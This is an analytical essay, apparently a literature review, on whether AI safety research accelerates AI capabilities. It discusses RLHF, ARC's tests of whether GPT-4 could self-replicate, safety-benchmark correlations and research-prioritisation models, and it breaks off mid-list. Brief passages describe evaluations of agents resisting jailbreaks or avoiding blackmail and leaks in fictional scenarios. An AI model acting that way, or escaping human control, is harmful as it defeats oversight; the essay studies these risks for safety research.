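Another commenter there is not reassured by this, because interpretability had produced just as few improvements in alignment. The only new alignment method they could name was a way of steering a model by adding numbers to its internal activity. They expect any general insight into networks to help capability more than alignment, because more people work on capability and the work is easier. This prediction is plausible, but by 2023 interpretability had done little for either capability or alignment.

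### Tests of dangerous capabilities and AutoGPT

ARC Evals, which later became METR, tested GPT-4 before its release to see whether it could survive and spread without human help. The testers connected the model to a program that ran in a loop and let it reason about its next step, run code, look at the result, and hand jobs to copies of itself. Given a little money and an account on a cloud service, GPT-4 failed at the task of earning more money and setting up more copies.

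OpenAI described ARC's tests when it released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023) followed three days later. On 30 March the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, a program that broke a user's goal into smaller tasks and had GPT-4 work through them with little supervision. IBM's *What is AutoGPT?* describes it as a way to automate projects that would otherwise need many separate prompts. That spring, a forum commenter suggested that ARC's tests had inspired AutoGPT through OpenAI's description of them, but thought this had made no more than a few weeks' difference because plenty of other people were building similar things.

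The suggestion is based on resemblance and timing, and GPT-4's release explains the timing equally well. Around the same time, the venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima made a similar program called BabyAGI. He told Ars Technica that he was inspired by "HustleGPT", a craze that March for asking GPT-4 to run a small business. Since the previous autumn, developers had also been using a software package called LangChain to connect language models to tools. If AutoGPT had never existed, people who wanted an agent that spring would have used BabyAGI.

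AutoGPT was hugely popular but not very useful. According to a commenter under *On AutoGPT*, users most often tested it with "make paperclips", a joke about a famous thought experiment in which an AI destroys the world to make them. Later that year, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four simple agents for METR, and these could complete only the easiest of 12 tasks. Agents became much more useful after the labs used reinforcement learning to train the models themselves for long tasks. AutoGPT did not involve any such training.

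Even if ARC's tests brought AutoGPT forward by three weeks, nearly all of that head start had disappeared by the summer. Some money and attention may have arrived sooner, but the tests probably moved the date of AGI by hours at most.

Christiano, who advised the testers, defended this sort of openness in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He argued that telling the world what models and agents can do reduces risk even if it attracts investment. He extended this argument to small improvements in agent design that testers couldn't easily separate from their results. A commenter agreed about sharing results but doubted that better agents were good for safety. Christiano liked agents that split a task into steps people could follow, but the commenter expected developers to train agents end to end with reinforcement learning instead. Developers have largely done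 so, which weakens one reason for accepting the speed-up but doesn't make the speed-up any larger.

Tests can also speed up AI by giving developers a score to compete on. One reader of METR's report on its four agents worried about this. METR had published only how many of the agents completed each task, which made the models harder to rank but withheld little from anyone interested in the overall level of danger.

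### A history of three labs

In August 2026 Ngo published a much broader accusation. He argues that people at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic gradually broadened the idea of alignment research until it included much of what went into building the companies' products. He calls the result *pessimization*, producing the opposite of one's stated goals.

Dario Amodei argued for larger language models at OpenAI partly because safety researchers needed a model they could talk to about human values. He later led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 chips. Schulman's team then built WebGPT, which could search the internet. Ngo remembers Schulman presenting it as alignment work, on the theory that a model would be more honest if it could look things up. Several alignment researchers joined the team, and one team member described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

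DeepMind's leaders had expected AGI to come from agents in simulated worlds and paid little attention to language models until Irving arrived from OpenAI. He helped start Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, in 2020, and then led the work on Sparrow. In its first paper, Anthropic proposed to tackle alignment "directly" by building a general assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. Ngo objects that no such assistant existed yet, so Anthropic was inventing the product to have something to align.

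RLHF fits this account well. Safety researchers helped build the early chatbots at all three labs, and some of them reassured themselves that somebody else would do it otherwise, although that person was often another safety researcher. Anthropic had a working chatbot before ChatGPT came out, and Amodei has said the company held it back for fear of speeding up the race. If OpenAI had also waited, the release of chatbots might have been delayed for longer than either company would have guessed by looking only at the other.

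The other two cases do not fit well, because university researchers built H3 and a game developer built AutoGPT, and none of them had to describe their work as alignment research. Ngo himself admires Anthropic's early interpretability research.

Much of the acceleration he describes also came from deliberate capability work, such as training GPT-3, starting Gopher and founding a new frontier lab, rather than as a side effect of safety research. People justified this work by its expected benefits for safety. Christiano, whom Ngo criticises at length, takes a similar view in his comments. He thinks the best argument that safety-minded people did harm concerns their part in training language models and has little to do with RLHF. Soares's request to stay out of capability research would have covered that work. His exemption for regretted side effects would have applied to the research that inspired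 H3 and to ARC's tests.

Ngo's history is a participant's account, drawn from memory, conversations and two recent books, and it depends heavily on his reading of other people's motives. He has already withdrawn his criticism of Amodei for publishing a paper on *scaling laws*, which showed how predictably language models improve with size. Commenters had replied that OpenAI held the paper back for about six months and that Amodei had reportedly opposed releasing it. Ngo doesn't estimate how much later AI advances would otherwise have happened, because he thinks nobody can do this reliably. He isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, but he objects to people using calculations they couldn't check to justify work they already wanted to do.

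Sam Marks leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which works on supervising AI at tasks people struggle to judge. In a reply under *What just happened?*, he accepts that alignment work has made AI more profitable and drawn in investment, but he thinks Ngo simply assumes it did almost nothing for safety. Current models mostly don't cause havoc and do much of their reasoning in words that people can read. Marks gives safety researchers some of the credit for this, while Ngo attributes most of it to luck.

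Marks also defends starting with RLHF as ordinary good science. If debate seemed to improve a model, researchers would have to compare it with plain human feedback to find out whether the debating had helped. This fairly answers the charge that Christiano should have skipped RLHF, though it doesn't show that he had to work on it in 2017. Marks is most convincing when he speaks against his own interest. He publishes less than he used to, partly because some of his safety work makes models more valuable commercially and he would have to argue with colleagues for permission. So safety work still overlaps with capabilities work in 2026, at least in his part of the field.

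Any such history also leaves out ideas that people kept to themselves. Ngo credits the independent researcher Janus with knowing that models do better when they reason step by step, more than a year before this became common knowledge, and with saying little about it. Jan Kulveit, who works with a research group in Prague, recalls that in early 2023 the group discussed giving models a scratchpad to think on and software to help them act, and deliberately wrote nothing about it. Other people soon developed all of these ideas. This only partly supports Krueger's view that somebody else usually does the work, because we don't hear about withheld ideas that are still secret.

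### Revising the 1 in 1,000

The worked example assumes that 1 in 1,000 researchers makes a large discovery, one that brings AGI forward by about five weeks after allowing for what other people would have done anyway. If Habryka is right about RLHF, it was roughly that large. If about 300 people had worked on technical AI safety by the time of ChatGPT, one such discovery among them is more than three times the assumed rate, and would raise the researcher's expected total speed-up from 81 minutes to almost three and a half hours. If Christiano is right, RLHF brought AGI forward by only a few days, so the record contains no large discovery and 1 in 1,000 may be too high.

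However, the average covers safety researchers in very different positions. The people who brought RLHF to language models worked at a leading lab, where they could experiment on its best models and put the result into a product. If 50 of the 300 were in a position like that, the rate for them is 1 in 50, and each could expect to bring AGI forward by about 18 hours. The researcher with the 10% saving is among the other 250, and none of the cases from that group comes close to five weeks. That is consistent with a chance of 1 in 1,000, or a much smaller one.

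## Testing whether a project raises general capability

Judging what RLHF and the work on induction heads had done for capability took years, but a researcher usually wants to know her project's effect on capability while it is still running. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed two checks for this in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. One is a questionnaire about the project, and the other compares a model's safety and general capability scores before and after a change.

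Both checks address the problem that a safety score can rise just because the model has become more intelligent. Greater intelligence can make a model more dangerous as well as safer, so the overall risk may not have fallen.

### The written check

Hendrycks and Mazeika call the questionnaire an x-risk sheet, after "existential risk", the risk of a disaster from which humanity could never recover. Eight of its 15 questions are about how the work might make advanced AI safer. Six are about the balance between safety and capability. For two of these, the researcher explains in her own words why the work helps safety more than capability, and how it might speed up AI anyway. The other four have boxes to tick:

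- *General tasks:* does the work advance tasks that capability researchers usually study?
- *General goals:* does it help with any of a long list of abilities, including prediction, efficiency, reasoning, planning, helpfulness and following clear instructions?
- *Correlation with general aptitude:* do intelligence or education strongly predict this skill in people?
- *Safety via capabilities:* does safety improve along with other capabilities, or because of them?

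A tick counts against the work, though not decisively. The researcher with the 10% saving would have to tick the box for general goals, because efficiency is on the list.

The question about aptitude is there because people are the only general intelligences we can study so far. It is a rough guide at best, because a skill that tends to accompany intelligence in people, such as arithmetic, can exist without it in a machine, such as a pocket calculator.

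Hendrycks and Mazeika also filled in sheets for five existing papers, including one that Hendrycks had co-written about whether AI agents behave morally in text adventure games. The team behind that paper had modified a popular software library for its experiments so that GPT-2 generated text more efficiently. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention this on the sheet as a possible speed-up but leave the box for general goals empty because other tools already did much the same. They are probably right that this limited the harm, but the question was whether the work improved efficiency, and it did.

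### How two teams answered

In 2023 a team that included Hendrycks introduced *representation engineering*, a way of finding the activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, then strengthening or weakening it. The researchers wrote on their sheet that this did not improve general capabilities "in any broad way", because they left the underlying model fixed and only slightly adjusted its behaviour. The only danger they named was that people might worry less about deceptive AI and race harder to build AI.

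Their own results suggest this is too optimistic. They tested Llama 2 models on ARC, a set of school science questions that researchers often use to measure general capability. The smallest model got 43% of the questions right when they asked it to rate how truthful each answer was, and 56% when they read the answer from its internal activity instead. The two larger models gained about five points each. Some of the gap probably comes from a weak comparison, because asking for a rating in words is a clumsy way to get an answer. Still, a fixed model can become more useful if people find a better way to get at what it knows. Hendrycks had pointed out this risk in an earlier forum post, writing that lie detection could uncover hidden knowledge in models, but the sheet does not mention it.

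Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) were more candid in *The Expertise Problem*, admitting that better RLHF could speed up AI and might help with sequential decision-making and research. They expected their work to reduce risk overall but said they were uncertain. RLHF usually treats everyone who compares a model's answers as equally reliable. The researchers simulated four raters with different areas of expertise and tested training that always consulted the best rater for each comparison. In one task, a simulated walking robot trained this way scored 890, compared with 259 when the training picked raters at random.

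They also argued that their main contribution was to describe a problem, which is fair, since raters' expertise can't be observed in a real system. But they answered the question about general aptitude with just "No", even though working out who knows what they are talking about seems like something intelligent people do better. They had no measurement to support their expectation of a net benefit.

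The questionnaire's basic weakness is that researchers assess their own work, usually just before they publish it. A team that thinks hard about the dangers also ends up with answers that look worse than those of a team that overlooks them. The questionnaire is more useful early in a project, when the answers can still affect what the researchers measure, and it would be better still if a sceptical colleague filled it in.

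### The measured check

To check this by measurement, the researcher first tests how much her method improves a safety score. She then tests whether the method could also raise general capability, using a stand-in such as accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If the safety score improves and the capability score barely changes, she has some evidence of differential progress.

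Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate this with anomaly detection, which means noticing that an input is unlike anything the model saw in training. They plotted the ImageNet accuracy of image models against how well the models detected anomalies. Among ordinary models, the more accurate ones also detected anomalies better. A method that mainly raised accuracy therefore improved detection too, but only by as much as one would expect from the gain in accuracy. Other methods improved detection without raising accuracy much, and only these count as differential progress.

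So it isn't enough to compare the new model with the old one. The researcher should also ask how safe an ordinary model would be if it were as capable as the new one. One simple way to write this is:

safety gain beyond the default = change in safety − b × change in capability

where b is the number of points by which the safety score usually rises when capability rises by one point.

She also has to hold computation constant. If the researcher with the 10% saving stopped training each model when it reached its usual quality, both models would get the same scores, and the improvement would show up only as lower spending on chips.

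Many safety researchers already run capability benchmarks to check that their methods don't make models less capable. *SEDATE* (2026), which reduces aggression in language models by intervening on a small set of artificial neurons, compares seven models with and without the intervention on five capability benchmarks to show that they had not become less useful. The same comparison would also show whether they had become more capable, without any further tests.

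### Safetywashing

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) applied similar reasoning to safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety. They wanted to know which benchmarks make this easy.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models, and they used it as each model's capability score. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means identical rankings, zero means no relationship, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend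 to do worse on the safety benchmark.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| RMS calibration error | Is as confident as it should be | 20% |
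| GCG | Resists automatically generated jailbreaks | −28% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behaviour in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. QuALITY is included because researchers have used it to study how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

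The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of subject. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose one model is always 70% confident and is right 70% of the time, while another is always 95% confident and is right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, a common measure for which lower is better, adds a penalty for uncertainty to the calibration error. The penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the first model and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the second, so the second looks more than four times better calibrated only because it is more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for RMS calibration error, which leaves out the penalty.

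These correlations are across different models, so they don't show what a particular method does to one model. A researcher can improve the Brier score of a fixed model by correcting its overconfidence, without teaching it anything. Ren and colleagues accept this, but argue that a rule of holding the model fixed would erode, because once a benchmark is popular people will raise their scores in whatever way is easiest, including by using a bigger model. That is a good reason for the field to prefer benchmarks like RMS calibration error, but a careful researcher can still run a fair comparison on her own model.

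They also conclude that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide for machine learning research, which goes well beyond their evidence. Correlations among 2024 models show that some arguments were a poor guide to what benchmarks measure, but they can't show whether theorists are wrong about future systems.

### What later studies found

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* and partly confirmed the result. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to one another, although the relationship with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, or wrongly refuse harmless ones, were exceptions to this pattern.

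One of their examples is BBQ, a test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to choose which of them is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be sexist, or it may just be bad at reasoning. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model.

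Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks often resembled each other because they used the same format, such as having an AI model grade the answers. If a researcher uses multiple-choice questions for both of her scores, the scores might rise together only because her model has become better at multiple choice.

The results for agents are less consistent. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, gave about 20 models two tests of knowledge and compared the scores with the models' behaviour. Models with higher scores tended to be better at completing customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Scores had almost no correlation with resisting jailbreaks (0.08). *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined agents are to do dangerous things, likewise found a correlation of only about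 0.10 between safety and general quality. These results mostly fit Ren and colleagues' suspicion that tests of moral knowledge follow capability more closely than tests of behaviour do.

The exact figures depend a lot on which models the researchers include. When Wang and colleagues roughly doubled the number of models, one figure changed from −0.44 to −0.16 and another from 0.08 to 0.34. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, disappeared among 18. On one of those benchmarks, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored better than five of the 21 real models. Before trusting an improvement, a researcher should work out what score a model would get if it were too cautious to be useful.

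A benchmark can have a low correlation with capability and still be a poor measure of safety in general. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the code from *Safetywashing* to compare benchmarks that had seemed distinct from capability. Apart from three jailbreak tests, many of them had little correlation with one another, so an improvement on one may not mean an improvement on the others.

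### Commercial value and borrowed ideas

Paul Christiano raised the main objection to the measured check in an online exchange with Hendrycks in early 2023. Companies can't use AI in many products because it is unreliable, so safety research that makes it more reliable in practice will make those products more valuable, even if the model's benchmark scores stay the same. He thought making models more honest would have the same effect, since confident false statements were a major obstacle to releasing chatbots. More valuable products attract investment, which pays for more chips and researchers.

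Hendrycks replied that he was concerned with general capability, which researchers can measure and which he considered the dominant factor in AI development. He agreed that companies are more likely to deploy systems that people see as safe, but thought this sped up AI very little compared with working on capability directly. He argued that if researchers had to avoid anything that might attract investment, they could not even discuss the dangers of AI. He also distinguished truthfulness, which requires accurate beliefs and therefore capability, from honesty, which only requires a model to report the beliefs it has.

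RLHF fits this reply poorly. In the exchange, Hendrycks himself blamed InstructGPT for bringing ChatGPT forward and drawing billions of dollars into AI. OpenAI had reported that RLHF made the model worse on several standard language benchmarks, and had changed the training to limit the losses. InstructGPT would have passed the measured check on those benchmarks but failed the questionnaire, because helpfulness and following clear instructions are both on the list of general goals.

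Christiano's objection means that a researcher who cares about investment should also ask whether her result would help a company launch a product it would otherwise hold back. But he did not conclude that safety researchers should avoid commercially valuable work.

The measured check also misses what other people may build on an idea. Anthropic's paper on induction heads was meant to explain how models work and proposed no safety method to score, but it helped the H3 team design a new kind of network. Only the question about how the work might speed up AI covers such uses, and the answer depends on what the researcher can imagine. One sample sheet gives a good answer, that anomaly detection might improve *active learning* (in which a model helps to choose the examples it trains on) but that few ideas had crossed over so far. On the sheet for a theoretical paper about why AI systems might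 seek power, the answer is "N/A".

### A worked example

Suppose the researcher from the earlier example now wants to stop models from repeating common falsehoods. She adds a short correction wherever a falsehood appears in the training text. She trains five copies of the original model and five with the corrections, each with the same amount of computation. She also trains the original model with twice as much computation, to see the effect of greater capability alone. All the scores are invented.

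| Model | Questions about misconceptions answered truthfully | General capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 41.0 |
| Original, twice the computation | 46% | 45.0 |
| With corrections | 52% | 42.0 |

She fills in the questionnaire first. She ticks general tasks, because capability researchers also work on answering factual questions, and general goals, because the questionnaire lists informativeness among them. Educated people presumably believe fewer misconceptions, so she ticks general aptitude as well. She can't answer the question about safety via capabilities until she has seen the scores. She writes that the project might speed up AI if a lab added corrections to text about mathematics or programming.

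Doubling the computation raised truthfulness by six points and capability by four, so b is 1.5. The corrections raised truthfulness by 12 points and capability by one:

12 − 1.5 × 1 = 10.5 points

Most of the improvement is therefore more than she would expect from a slightly more capable model, and she leaves the last box empty.

The extra point of capability can't be dismissed as negligible beside this, because the two scores have different units. It is also unlikely to be chance. If identical runs typically vary by about 0.4 points, the difference between two averages of five runs would vary by only about 0.25. Doubling the computation added four points, so one point is worth about a quarter of a doubling, or 19% more computation. By the earlier formula, the field would normally take about 35 days to make that much progress, compared with 19 days for the 10% saving. With the same chances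 of success at scale and adoption, the expected speed-up is about 51 minutes instead of 28.

She concludes that the corrections improve the balance between safety and capability, but also raise general capability more than the trick she was worried about. She could try adding the corrections only in the last tenth of training, since Tice and colleagues got most of their safety benefit that way, and see whether the extra point disappears.

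She can't tell from either score how much more a company could earn from a chatbot that repeats fewer falsehoods, or whether the results would hold for a much larger model. She also hasn't tested the idea about mathematics and programming. She could test it on her small model, but if it worked, she would have made a capability discovery.

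## Weighing faster AI against the safety gained

The researcher's corrections made her small models more truthful, but would also bring AGI forward by an expected 51 minutes. To decide whether that is a good trade, she has to weigh the safety gained against the time lost.

*Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, a short forum post, recommends judging a piece of work by comparing how much it improves the chance of a good outcome with how much it shortens timelines. Safety researchers often argue instead about whether the work counts as alignment or capability. On this view, RLHF counts as both, and the complaint against it is that it shortened timelines too much for the safety it provided. It helps a lot with the alignment a company needs to sell a chatbot, but not much with what is needed to stop a superintelligence from killing everyone.

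The post's writer expects that people who join a lab to work on alignment will usually look for a project with a good ratio of safety gained to AI progress, fail to find one, and settle for something they can barely defend to their friends. People who have many ideas and drop them easily will probably do better than people devoted to one big idea. It therefore helps to compare several projects before starting, when rejecting one is easiest.

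### How good the ratio has to be

*FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* (Gooen and Shovelain, 2015) works out a threshold. (FAI stands for "friendly AI", an older name for aligned AI.) S is the amount of safety research left before anyone can build a safe AGI, and K is the amount of capability research left before anyone can build any AGI. If K reaches zero first, the AGI will be unsafe.

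A project that contributes s to safety and k to capability leaves S − s and K − k. It helps if less safety research now remains for each unit of capability research:

(S − s) ÷ (K − k) < S ÷ K

Multiplying both sides by K and by K − k gives K(S − s) < S(K − k). Subtracting KS from both sides leaves −Ks < −Sk, which is the same as Ks > Sk. Dividing by K and k gives the threshold:

s ÷ k > S ÷ K

Suppose 2,000 units of safety research and 20 units of capability research remain, so the threshold is 100. A project that produces 20 units of safety and one of capability has a ratio of 20, which is below the threshold. It leaves 1,980 units of safety and 19 of capability, a ratio of about 104, so the problem has become harder. If 200 units of capability research remained instead, the threshold would be 10 and the same project would help.

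A project whose ratio of safety to capability is below the threshold increases how much safety work everyone else must do each year. Suppose capability research advances by 20 units a year, so the 200 units needed for AGI take ten years. Safety researchers must then average 200 units a year to finish their 2,000 in time. A project that produces 30 units of safety and 4 of capability has a ratio of 7.5, below the threshold of 10. With that project, AGI arrives in 9.8 years, and everyone else must average 201 units a year to finish the other 1,970.

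But suppose safety researchers manage only 100 units a year. They would finish ten years late, and the same project would reduce this to 9.9 years. Anyone who values being less late should therefore accept a lower ratio, here anything above 5. The stricter threshold makes sense for people who expect safety research to speed up until it roughly keeps pace.

The researcher can't count units of research, but she can measure both the safety gained and the speedup to AI in time. If 1,000 people work on safety and she is a typical one, a year of her work brings safety research forward by a thousandth of a year, or 526 minutes. If the corrections take her a year, they speed up AI by 104 minutes, which is the 51 minutes plus the 53 added in the earlier estimate for a rare large discovery. The ratio of safety gained to AI speedup is then about 5. It has to be above 1 to make safety research less late,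 and above 2 to meet Gooen and Shovelain's threshold in the example, where safety needs 20 years and AGI is ten years away.

She passes easily, but the comparison is biased in her favour. The 104 minutes are already discounted because other people could make the same capability discovery, but the 526 minutes are not discounted for the chance that others would have made her safety discovery. If she also counts only a fifth of the safety gain, it falls to 105 minutes and the project barely breaks even. A fifth is probably too low, because fewer people work on safety. Still, a researcher who discounts her side effects because others would have caused them anyway has to discount her safety results for the same reason.

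A ratio is also a poor way to rank projects that pass. One that achieves almost nothing and has no side effects has a perfect ratio. For ranking, she can treat the threshold as an exchange rate and subtract:

net gain = s − (S ÷ K) × k

With a threshold of 10, a project that produces 30 units of safety and two of capability has a net gain of 10. A project that produces one unit of safety and no capability has a net gain of one.

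Gooen and Shovelain also considered an organisation that wants to guarantee that safety research finishes in time. With the same numbers, and 100 units of safety research a year coming from everyone else, the organisation has to produce another 100 a year even if none of its capability findings leak. Each unit of capability findings it leaks per year raises that requirement by 10 units a year. So a project can easily pass the threshold while the world is still doing far too little safety research to finish in time.

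The weakest assumption is that an AGI is either safe or disastrous from the moment somebody builds it. One commenter on the post calls this the most controversial assumption and hopes it is false. If people can study an early AGI for years and correct it, some safety research can wait until that AGI exists. Another commenter thinks alignment research may mostly consist of turning alignment into an ordinary capability problem, such as improving reinforcement learning. In that case, safety would require some capability research, and it would be a mistake to treat all such research as harmful to safety.

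### Safety work that has to be done in sequence

The threshold treats all units of safety research as interchangeable. Nate Soares objects that some research takes a fixed number of years no matter how many people work on it. He occasionally hears people defend a project by arguing that it advances alignment more than capability, and he thinks most projects defended this way do more harm than good.

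In his toy model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in jobs that take one person five years each. The other 100 fall into four chunks of 25 consecutive years, and nobody can finish a chunk any sooner. If four people take the long chunks and everyone else shares the 180 shorter jobs, the number of people required depends on how far away AGI is:

| Years until AGI | People required |
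|---|---|
| 40 | 27 |
| 35 | 30 |
| 30 | 34 |
| 25 | 40 |
| 24 | No number is enough |

More researchers can make up for lost time only while the longest chunk of work still fits into the years that remain. With 40 years left, three more people can make up for losing five years, but with 25 left, losing even one year leaves too little time for that chunk.

Soares's example shows how badly the threshold can fail. In it, AGI is 26 years away, and a project completes all 900 person-years of parallel work but brings AGI two years closer. That is 450 person-years of safety work for each year lost, while the threshold is only 1,000 ÷ 26, or about 38. The project far exceeds the threshold, yet it leaves too little time to finish the four long chunks.

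He thinks observing how current models behave is mostly parallel work, which many people can do at once, while theoretical work is more serial. A field may have to develop a slightly wrong set of concepts, train a new generation in it, and wait for one of them to see what is wrong. He is more willing to accept side effects from theoretical research for this reason, and because he expects theorists to be more careful about publishing.

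The arithmetic is sound, but the 25 years and the split between serial and parallel work are invented. Some commenters expect alignment to be more like engineering, which can advance very quickly when a country puts enough people on it, as in wartime. AI systems may also be able to complete a long chain of reasoning faster than people would, although Soares expects little time to remain once systems that capable exist.

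One commenter also points out that building AGI may have serial steps of its own. If AGI has to wait for a slow sequence of discoveries, a safety project that speeds up only the parallel part of capability research does not make AGI arrive any sooner.

Lost time also matters only if AGI would otherwise have arrived just after the last long chunk was finished. If alignment needs 25 more years and AGI is five years away, losing an hour makes no difference. The researcher doesn't know either date, but suppose she thinks AGI could arrive anywhere from ten years before the last chunk is finished to ten years after, with every gap equally likely. The chance that losing 104 minutes decides the outcome is then 104 minutes divided by 20 years, or about 1 in 100,000. Her project is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success by more than that.

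On the same assumption, the harm from losing a month is 1 in 240, or 0.4%. A reply to Soares gives a much lower figure, based on a guess that doubling the time between understanding roughly how AGI will work and having strong superintelligence is worth 0.5% to 1% of the future's value. If that time is five years, the harm from losing a month is only 0.01% to 0.02%. People can therefore agree on how much a project speeds up AI and still disagree by a factor of 17 to 34 about the harm.

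### What a result makes possible next

Two projects can have the same ratio today and lead to very different research later. Charlie Steiner, in *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, compares research to the technology tree in a strategy game, where each discovery unlocks others. Some branches end in a safe superintelligence and others in a dangerous one. The players want different things, such as knowledge, profit, or whichever superintelligence is nearest. In this game, a discovery is good if giving it to all the players makes a safe superintelligence more likely to come first.

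Steiner thinks a strong player, who can choose where the field goes, should take the shortest path to safety that doesn't pass too close to danger. A weak player can't choose the field's direction, and should instead predict it and prepare research that will make the resulting AI safer. Most safety researchers are weak players. A very good safety method for a kind of AI that nobody builds may be worth less than a modest one for the models that labs train.

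Steiner worries less about alignment work that makes existing products 5% better than about work that enables an entirely new capability. RLHF is useful both to companies and for alignment because it gets a system to do what people want. A better version is usually better for both purposes, which limits the danger somewhat. But a researcher might study *robustness*, the ability to cope with unusual inputs, as one step in a larger alignment plan. A company could use her work to make models competent in new areas and ignore the rest of the plan.

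Steiner also doesn't think such a researcher can assume that her work will matter little because so many others work on AI. By a rough count there were 300,000 people working on AI and 300 on alignment, but only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning at ICML 2022, a major machine learning conference. Most of these concerned present-day products. Steiner guesses that a safety researcher has the equivalent of about ten competitors working on the same problem with powerful AI in mind. Arguments about replaceability often mistakenly count everyone in AI when only a few people might make the discovery.

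A researcher can sketch the part of the tree that her result might affect and write a brief scenario for each use. Steiner suggests asking who else would want the result and how they might use it for something unrelated to alignment. The researcher's 10% saving makes an existing step more efficient and seems unlikely to unlock much else. Her corrections might lead to a general way of repairing training text, including text about mathematics and programming, so they deserve more caution than the saving, even though the two discoveries have similar expected speed-ups.

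Drawing the tree accurately is much harder. Christiano expected RLHF to lead to methods like debate much sooner than it did, and companies benefited in the meantime. A rough tree can show which uses to worry about, but estimating a project's value is close to guesswork when it depends on three or four future steps.

### Methods that make safety profitable

Some people argue that making AI more capable can be an advantage for a safety method, because companies adopt methods that improve their products. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, from 2024, starts from the usual idea of an *alignment tax*, which is what a developer gives up, in money or performance, by building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. If the tax is negative, the aligned system is better or cheaper, and a company that cares only about performance will choose it.

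Defenders of this argument want alignment research to produce methods that inherently improve both capability and safety, not just any capability gain. A developer who wants the strongest possible AI would then have a reason to use these methods instead of ones that give similar gains without the safety. Such a method could draw the whole industry onto a safer branch of the technology tree.

The main difficulty is that companies may be able to adopt the part of a technique that makes AI more capable without the part that makes it safer. A commenter under *The case for a negative alignment tax* gives the example of getting an AI agent to consider, before it acts, whether the action will work, what it will cost, and whether it is ethical. Considering the ethics takes slightly longer, so that part still has a small positive alignment tax.

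Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent completes 60% of its tasks without thinking ahead. Thinking about whether its actions will work raises this to 75%, and thinking about ethics as well lowers it to 74%. A company will compare the ethical agent with the one that completes 75%, so the tax is one percentage point. The tax appears negative only when the ethical agent is compared with the original one. The alignment research has improved both the safe and the unsafe agent, but the unsafe one still completes more tasks.

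The argument therefore works best when the safety and capability benefits can't be separated. RLHF comes close, because the training that makes a chatbot follow requests also makes it useful, and companies adopted it quickly without being forced to. But *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* criticises this case because the alignment companies wanted was not the alignment that matters most. Before counting a capability gain as a benefit, a researcher should check that a company can't get it without the safety, and that this kind of safety would still matter in a much more capable system.

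### Making AI better at philosophy

By 2026 researchers were arguing about projects that deliberately improve a capability, such as the attempt by Caspar Oesterheld's team to make models better at conceptual, or philosophy-like, reasoning. Supporters hope that better models could do more alignment research. MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)* describes the plan as improving skills that would be good for the future but that ordinary training will improve little or may even damage, for example by teaching models to flatter people.

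Oesterheld's team began by measuring conceptual reasoning with an index that combines three benchmarks, described in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). The largest, LMCA, makes up 60% of the index and contains 1,461 arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. A model rates each argument and scores higher the closer its ratings are to those of human experts. The second benchmark tests whether a model's beliefs are consistent. For instance, a model should not consider two events together more likely than one of them alone. The third has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, many about agents that interact with near copies of themselves.

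A score of 0 means random guessing, and the team estimates that the highest achievable score is about 91 because the experts' ratings are noisy. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, at 73.6. The best scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and the team loosely expected LMCA to become too easy in about a year. One weakness is that Emery Cooper rated nearly all the arguments, so a model can improve partly by learning one person's judgement. But a group of four to six people also independently rated about 50 of the arguments, and on arguments with more than one rater, the raters agreed with one another much more than with the models.

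In an update on the fundraising site Manifund, the team called conceptual research "differentially useful" for AI safety compared with capability research. It planned to use its dataset to build a critic, a model that writes good objections to an argument. When the index came out, Cooper wrote that posts properly arguing for this kind of work were still to come.

### The trilemma and the reply

A forum critic, whose example of "let's think step by step" came up earlier, calls this kind of work a bad bet. The critic finds it hard to believe all three of the following claims:

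- Outsiders can make AI much better at conceptual reasoning.
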